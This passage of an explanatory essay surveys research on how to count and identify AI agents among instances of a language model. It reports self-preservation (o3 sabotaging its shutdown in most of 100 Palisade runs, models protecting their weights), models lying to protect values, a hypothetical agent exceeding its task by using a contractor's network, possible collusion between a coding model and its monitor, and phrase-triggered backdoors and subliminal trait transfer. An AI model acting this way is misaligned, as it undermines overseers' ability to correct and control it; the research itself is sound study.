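Most instances also have different contexts, and whether they then count as one agent or several depends on what we take the agent to be. There are several candidates, because developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples.

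| The agent is | If someone duplicates a conversation | If the developer slightly retrains the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | There are now two agents with a shared past | A conversation that continues has changed its program halfway |
| The exact weights | There is still one agent | There is a new agent |
| Everything from one pretraining run | There is still one agent | It is the same agent |
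| A role in training | There is still one agent | It is the same agent if the role's incentives stay the same |
| A persona, or stable character | There is still one agent, unless the two conversations take on different characters | It is the same agent if the character survives |

Counting by exact weights is as strict as CliqueBot, because even an update that changes no reply produces a new agent. Counting by pretraining run is very loose. If developers fine-tuned one version of a model to write code and another to catch the first one cheating, the two would count as a single agent. That can still be the right count if the worry is that they will secretly cooperate, since models with a common origin may have similar goals and internal concepts.

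Context also matters because it determines whether a model can reuse its earlier internal calculations. Suppose a model writes a program, and the user then asks it in the same conversation to look for security flaws. The calculations from the first request are still available when the model answers the second, so a signal hidden in them could affect both answers. If the user instead puts new instructions in front of the old text, the model has to recalculate everything after them, and the calculations will differ even though the old words are the same.

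Instances with the same weights can be treated as different agents if they are trained in different roles. In one training method, the same model plays two debaters and a judge. The developers reward the debaters for winning and the judge for accuracy, so it may be useful to think of the debaters as one agent and the judge as another. This makes sense only if the model can tell from its context which role it has, because otherwise it can't behave differently in the two roles.

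### Whether an instance can be identified at all

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built from language models struggle to meet even the basic conditions for being an agent. An observer should be able to separate an agent from its surroundings, recognise it from one moment or session to the next, and describe it without contradiction. They give four reasons: the model keeps no record between calls, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can greatly change its answer, and it receives all its information about the world as tokens.

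The first two reasons are weaker than they seem. The context carries information from one step to the next, much as a state does in Moore's machines. Randomness makes a single answer poor evidence of identity, but an agent can still have stable probabilities, like the player who cooperates in 55% of rounds.

Perrier and Bennett make a better point when they add that the context isn't really the model's own memory, because a user or another program can shorten or rearrange it. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper, describes how this weakens an instance's position in an argument. Suppose a user tries to trick an instance into revealing a secret, and the instance refuses and explains which phrase made it suspicious. The user can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again without that phrase, and the instance will have no record of the first attempt.

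This user is like Moore's experimenter, who has several copies of a machine and can press a different button on each. *The Artificial Self* suggests that an AI in this position should reveal less in each exchange and rely more on fixed policies.

### What a model takes itself to be

A central claim of *The Artificial Self* is that self-models cause behaviour. A system that identifies with its weights might try to stop anyone from deleting them, while one that identifies with its persona might care more about getting its conversations into the next model's training data. The paper reports that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals does.

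A companion post, *Models differ in identity propensities*, describes two experiments that test which identities models prefer. In the first, the researchers gave each instance of 15 models from six companies one of seven descriptions of itself in its system prompt, then asked it to rate a switch to each of the seven on a scale from −2 to +2. They presented the descriptions in random order without names and ran 10 trials for each combination of model and starting description. The averages below leave out ratings of the description an instance already had.

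| Description | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model is its weights | +0.59 |
| The model is its character | +0.58 |
| The first description in different words | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research programme | −0.81 |
| A list of rules | −0.96 |
| The first description with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The almost identical scores for the first description and its rewording suggest that the models responded to meaning and not to particular phrases.

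The second experiment offered 13 of the models six coherent identities: the conversation, the weights, all the instances now running, the model family across versions, the character, and the model together with its tools and memory. A seventh prompt described the model only as an AI assistant with a certain name. Instances that started with any of the six identities chose to keep it in 75% to 96% of trials, while those with the bare prompt chose to switch in 84%. With the bare prompt, 11 of the 13 models preferred the character description.

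Two instances with the same weights can therefore defend different accounts of what they are because their prompts differ. Their answers are no better as evidence than those of the forked processes that both claimed to be the parent. The post acknowledges that training also affects the ratings, since developers teach models how to describe themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never preferred to remain "all the instances now running". The post speculates that OpenAI had trained it to avoid personas that spread from one conversation to another, and that this made it averse to collective identities in general.

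A later post, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, tests whether a model keeps a contradictory identity it already has, which the averages in the first experiment don't show. It finds that models can prefer to keep such an identity even when they are offered a coherent alternative, though the effect is weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. So a model's preference for a description of itself doesn't show that the description is true, or even that it could be true.

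*The Artificial Self* also warns that studying these self-models can change them. In one earlier experiment, models placed in a fictional scenario appeared to lie to protect their values. Transcripts of the experiment ended up in the training data of later models, and early versions of those models then repeated details from the scenario as though they were real.

The paper predicts that instances will be unusually good at coordinating with each other. One reader objected that this is true mainly of groups designed to work on a shared task. A shopper's agent and a crowd of sales agents would have no such reason to cooperate. The objection is sound even if these agents all run on the same weights, because copies can have different goals.

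### Counting agents for the law

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI app speed up their home internet. The app starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small free models to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can work out which system made the decision.

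Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks for the law. Thin identification connects each action to a human who may be responsible. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that acted. They think the law needs both, because owners often can't predict or monitor everything their systems do. Their argument requires only that the systems change their behaviour when the penalties change, not that they be conscious.

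They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. Now suppose both are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Then one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. This standard doesn't depend on how alike the twins are, so even exact copies count as two agents if each wants everything for itself, though they count as one if they care only about making paperclips.

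Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models do care about their copies. They cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. But this prompt also makes the shutdown permanent, and a model trained on human stories may have learned that characters fight permanent death. A better test would tell the model in every case that this instance will never run again, and vary only whether other copies exist.

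The proposed solution is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its AI managers would use a secret digital key to act for it, and could give other systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public record of owners would provide thin identification.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identification to emerge from competition. AI managers need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and fail.

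The key is enough to trace an action to an owner without settling which instances are the same agent. The forecast about competition depends on managers recognising which systems share their goals. Shared weights don't guarantee shared goals, because another instance's context may have given it different ones. Fines may also have little effect on an instance whose goals all concern its current conversation, if the A-corp pays only after that conversation ends.

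### Copies that someone can reset

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, asks whether having nothing to lose would eventually reveal that a copy is a copy. He studies AI clones of particular people, not two instances of one model. He measures how well a judge can distinguish the clone from the person as |2a − 1|, where a is the share of the judge's answers that are right. A judge who is right half the time scores 0, and one who is right 75% of the time scores 0.5. A judge who is always wrong scores 1, because that judge also tells the two apart but swaps their names.

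Brunet conjectures that the easier it is to copy and reset a clone, the easier it will tend to be to distinguish from a person over a long period. This depends on four conditions:

1. The clone has information about whether someone can reset it, and this affects how it behaves.
2. Events have lasting consequences for goals, resources or commitments that the clone takes into account.
3. The judges interact with it for a long time and look for signs of such consequences, such as caution or reluctance to go back on a promise.
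4. Nothing can cheaply imitate these signs for long without meeting the first two conditions.

Nobody has tested the conjecture, and Brunet knows of no study in which judges talked to a clone for weeks or months. He proposes an experiment that independently varies whether a clone believes it can be reset and whether its operator resets it. He predicts that the clone's caution will depend on the belief. A saved backup that nobody uses, and that the clone doesn't know about, can't affect its behaviour.

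The fourth condition seems the most doubtful, because language models learn from the writing of people who have to live with consequences. Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no reason to think that two instances of one model will become easier to tell apart, because if both are resettable and know it, both should show the same lack of caution.

A fair test also has to allow for how much a person's own answers vary. Brunet cites a study of 1,052 people in which models based on two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. He argues that over longer periods a good clone should respond as the person might have responded, but need not match the person's actual response.

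### Testing whether two services run the same model

An outsider can compare models by collecting many answers from each. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for services that offer Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Their test checks whether a service's answers differ from those of the original weights by more than random sampling would explain. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as storing the weights less precisely to save money. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave answers that didn't match those of the original weights.

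This tests agents that use random numbers for behavioural equivalence, but only on the prompts the testers chose. Each answer contains many random draws, so the test needs far fewer answers than the number of rounds it took to tell two coin-tossing players apart.

A hidden system prompt could cause a mismatch even if the weights are the same. The test could also miss a difference in weights. For example, someone could fine-tune a model to behave differently only when it sees a certain phrase, and the outputs could still match unless a prompt happened to include that phrase.

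### Whether models recognise their own writing

Models have had mixed results in identifying their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues tested ten newer models, and only four ever named themselves as the author of a text. Accuracy was rarely better than chance, and the models tended to attribute texts to the GPT and Claude families.

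A model could succeed at the first task by choosing the summary whose style is most familiar to it, without representing that style as its own. The bias towards famous names could come from training data, where GPT and Claude appear often. Both studies are about whether a text came from the same model, not whether it came from the same instance. If two exact copies could each have written a text, nothing in the text can show which one did.

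Knowing how one would behave is a separate ability. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, distinguishes having facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, and learning about oneself by introspection. As evidence of introspection, he cites a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues in which models predicted what they would do in hypothetical situations. On simple tasks, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. A model with this ability can also predict its copies if it knows what is in their contexts.

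### Whether models treat copies differently

Olivia Long and Carter Teplica tested four models in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), using a repeated game in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and the players split it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by contributing less. The researchers told the models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves.

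Believing that they were playing themselves significantly changed how much the models cooperated, but the direction depended on their other instructions. Models told to pursue the common good tended to cooperate less, while models told to be selfish tended to cooperate more.

Superrationality would predict the second result but not the first. Since the comparison varies what models are told, it measures the effect of believing that the other player is a copy. The word "yourself" may also lead the models to draw on stories about doubles, or discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, in their training data. Researchers could separate these explanations by independently varying the wording and whether the other player really has the same weights.

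### Traits that pass between related models

Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger effect of common origin in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, without the prompt, on about 10,000 of these sequences, which contained no words. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

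The trait generally did not pass between models with different origins. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which, according to the researchers, had started training from the same initial weights. This pattern makes it unlikely that the numbers contained a coded reference to owls that any model could read. Showing a model the same numbers in its context, without fine-tuning it, also did not transfer the preference.

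Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a student model starts with the same weights as its teacher did, and the teacher's weights have since changed slightly. One small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher overall, whatever the outputs are about. For example, one weight might affect both which digits a model chooses and how much it likes owls. If a change to that weight makes the teacher like owls more, the teacher will also write slightly different numbers, and a student that copies the numbers will adjust the same weight. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect the digits may have nothing to do with owls.

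In a 2025 follow-up study, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts in the training data was usually enough to prevent the effect. They also traced most of the transfer to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different ones.

A shared pretraining run is the candidate for "the same agent" that this experiment comes closest to testing. The teacher and student behave differently before the student is trained and have different weights afterwards, so they needn't be copies in any of the usual senses. But their common origin matters when one model is trained on another's output, because removing every mention of a trait from the text may be enough to stop the student from acquiring it if the models are unrelated, but may fail if they started from the same weights.
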